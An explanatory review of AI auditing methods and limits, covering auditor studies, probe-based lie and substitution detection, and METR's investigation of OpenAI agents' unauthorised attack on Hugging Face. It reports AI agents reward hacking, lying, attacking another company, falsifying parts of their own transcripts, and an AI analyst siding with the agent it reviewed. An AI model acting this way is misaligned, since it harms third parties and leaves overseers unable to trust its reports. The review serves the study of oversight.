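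Other kinds of context have less predictable effects. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested AI auditors that invent a situation to draw out a bad behaviour in another model. A panel of AI judges then scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. Some auditors also received records of how the audited model had behaved on a related test. One of the behaviours was *reward hacking*, in which a coding agent used a workaround to pass an impossible task. Scores for it rose in all four pairings of auditor and audited model when the auditor had these records, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

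Slater and colleagues found that the records raised the score when they framed the behaviour one way but made no difference when they framed it another way. A short summary of the related test, without any records, produced most of the same rise. Giving auditors a real codebase to make their situations more realistic lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study. A low score from such an audit may therefore reflect the auditor's materials as much as the model's conduct.

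### When queries are enough

An auditor can learn a great deal about a small model by querying it. For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient, then made three flawed copies of each model. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only submit patients' details and analyse the predictions that came back, and nobody told it that some models had planted flaws.

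Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. These flaws were far easier to find than a rare misbehaviour in a language model, since each affected a subgroup that made up 6% to 13% of the patients. Astra also wrote simplified versions of the models, which reproduced almost all of the variation in the models' predictions. Liu and Yang also let Astra see the weights of two of the unflawed models, but this barely improved its simplified versions.

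However, when Liu and Yang tested the 1,089 reported problems they could check against the model itself, 60% failed. Most of the failures were real jumps in risk that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A developer with only Astra's list would have had to test every item. A program that Liu and Yang wrote specifically to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

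Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, such as two symptoms that together raised the predicted risk more than expected. Only 11% of these relationships held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. An auditor who learns what a model computes by querying it still needs patient data to check whether the relationships hold in patients.

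### Trading access for data and computing power

Auditors and developers argue mostly about access, but an auditor who can't get more access might ask for more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues measured how far each of these can substitute for the others. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to carry out three audit tasks, and jointly varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries it was trained on, and how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it contained.

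The first task was to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for person *x*, and *a* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the gap is

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0] |

where E means the average. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) with gaps of different sizes, and tested the probes on classifiers they had not seen. More queries and larger probes reduced the error much more than access to internals did.

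A model's fairness gap is defined entirely by its outputs, so an auditor's main difficulty is collecting enough of them. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. An auditor who submits 50 applications from each group will typically misjudge the 20-point gap by about 10 points. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point.

This works only if the lender returns the model's real decisions. In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query by running the model on a different input and reporting that result. Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute input that resembled the original but made the model give the opposite answer with similar confidence. The probe had to classify each response as genuine or not.

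Probes that saw only the predictions did no better than guessing, with an AUROC near 0.50, even with 1,400 queries to each classifier and 100,000 parameters per probe. An approval looks the same whether it was meant for the auditor or for someone else. An auditor might eventually collect enough answers to predict what the model should say and notice departures, but these probes judged one response at a time. A lender could therefore change a few rejections to approvals to narrow its apparent gap, and an auditor who saw only the decisions could not tell.

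Giving the probe access to the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05, probably because that layer retains details of the input that later layers discard. Even with this access, the average AUROC was only about 0.69.

The developer in this experiment passed on real activations from the substitute input. Inventing activations should be difficult, because the developer would have to make all the layers consistent with each other, but Goyal and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test access to weights. An auditor with the weights could rerun the query and compare the answers, but would need to know that the developer actually used those weights.

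The third task was to distinguish lies from honest replies in four language models. Some instructions told the models to deceive users about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if a model given those instructions answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts but no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer.

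| Task | Benefit of more access | Benefit of more data | Benefit of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting substituted responses | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, if internals are visible | Little |
| Detecting lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first visible hidden layer, then 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

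An auditor could therefore accept less access in exchange for more queries in a fairness audit, but not when checking for substituted responses. In lie detection, whether this trade works depends on the model. Using only the text of replies, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so an access rule based on Gemma would give auditors too little access to Mistral's model.

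The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access to the hidden layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. The new lies included a model pretending not to know something after a user stated a harmful purpose, and a model choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. On the second kind, the detectors for two of the models were no better than guessing.

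More transcripts usually made the detectors slightly worse at recognising new lies, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie. The detectors may have learned to recognise that a model had instructions to deceive, which doesn't help if it lies for another reason. Auditors of a real model won't know in advance which kind of lie to expect, and may not have thousands of reliably labelled examples.

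For each combination of resources, Goyal and colleagues plotted whichever of 64 runs did best on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results than those plotted. But someone with a better method might do better with the same resources. The classifiers in the first two tasks had just five inputs, so those results are better evidence of which resource matters than of how well an audit of a commercial model would work.

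### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and the terms of their work.

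The researchers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, related incidents outside the chosen dates, and how training had produced the behaviour.

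The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data, and they spent six days on its premises in total. They could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could request data and question staff, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The researchers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

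The investigators also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. They could therefore study what the agents had done, but could not test whether the agents would do it again under different circumstances.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, it ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. METR checked the coverage by choosing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that agents whose transcripts were in the collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts,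 but matching them gave the investigators a better basis for judging completeness than OpenAI's assurance alone.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. But the agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of them, so a developer can hand over an unaltered transcript that is still partly false. All the falsified entries METR found were obvious small-scale tests, but METR acknowledges that more ambitious tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

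Many transcripts were too long for three people to read in the time they had, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Its analysis contained errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had presented some evidence misleadingly.

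OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. Where it did so, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers what kind of information was missing. METR also stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but the investigators had seen the removed material and could judge whether it mattered.

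OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR discloses that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Even an honest auditor in this position could soften its wording, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

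Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that outside auditors still lack settled authority. They object that the only external inquiry into such a serious incident was done by three people in six days, with a fixed list of questions and no access to the main model, and that OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish. METR calls the investigation an excellent precedent and notes that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave it more data than first planned.

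The transcripts gave the investigators good evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned. But nobody outside OpenAI assessed whether its safeguards had been adequate, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers of an audit how much the auditor took on trust. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and they move from mainly assessing a particular system to examining the company's systems and practices as a whole. At the fourth level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything material.

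Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all developers of frontier systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the most capable. They describe this level as the best of current practice. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. In January 2026, they considered the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

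The fourth level is more ambitious than an ordinary financial audit, which offers only reasonable assurance. The METR investigation doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because the investigators saw confidential records that few outsiders see but studied one incident rather than the whole company.

Some other proposals address weaknesses that later appeared in that investigation. Auditors could change the scope of an audit as new issues emerged. Companies could correct factual errors but could not unduly influence the conclusions. An audit's findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, because a developer can change a model within days of an auditor testing it.

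### Why developers withhold access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. Model internals and training methods are trade secrets, and logs can contain users' private information. Even API access carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used an API to work out properties of a model, extract training data, train a competing model on its answers, or get around its safeguards.

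Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. METR's experience is a reason for caution about such summaries, because its researchers struggled to catch their AI analysts' mistakes even with the original transcripts. An auditor with only the summaries would have no way to check them.

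In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer and so see more than a visiting auditor. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to using them and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture that month. By October, Reuters was reporting a dispute over how much of these reviews would be made public. Goyal and colleagues cite both developments and describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with less access but more independence.

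### What the law requires

A developer can set the terms of a voluntary arrangement. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents that carried out the attack were taking part in an evaluation.

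Laws that require audits or similar assessments mostly cover particular uses of AI. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor can measure that kind of bias fairly well from a tool's outputs, given enough queries and honest answers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would impose audit requirements on the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors under such a law would also have to look for deception and concealed objectives, and the developer's answers alone may not be enough for that.
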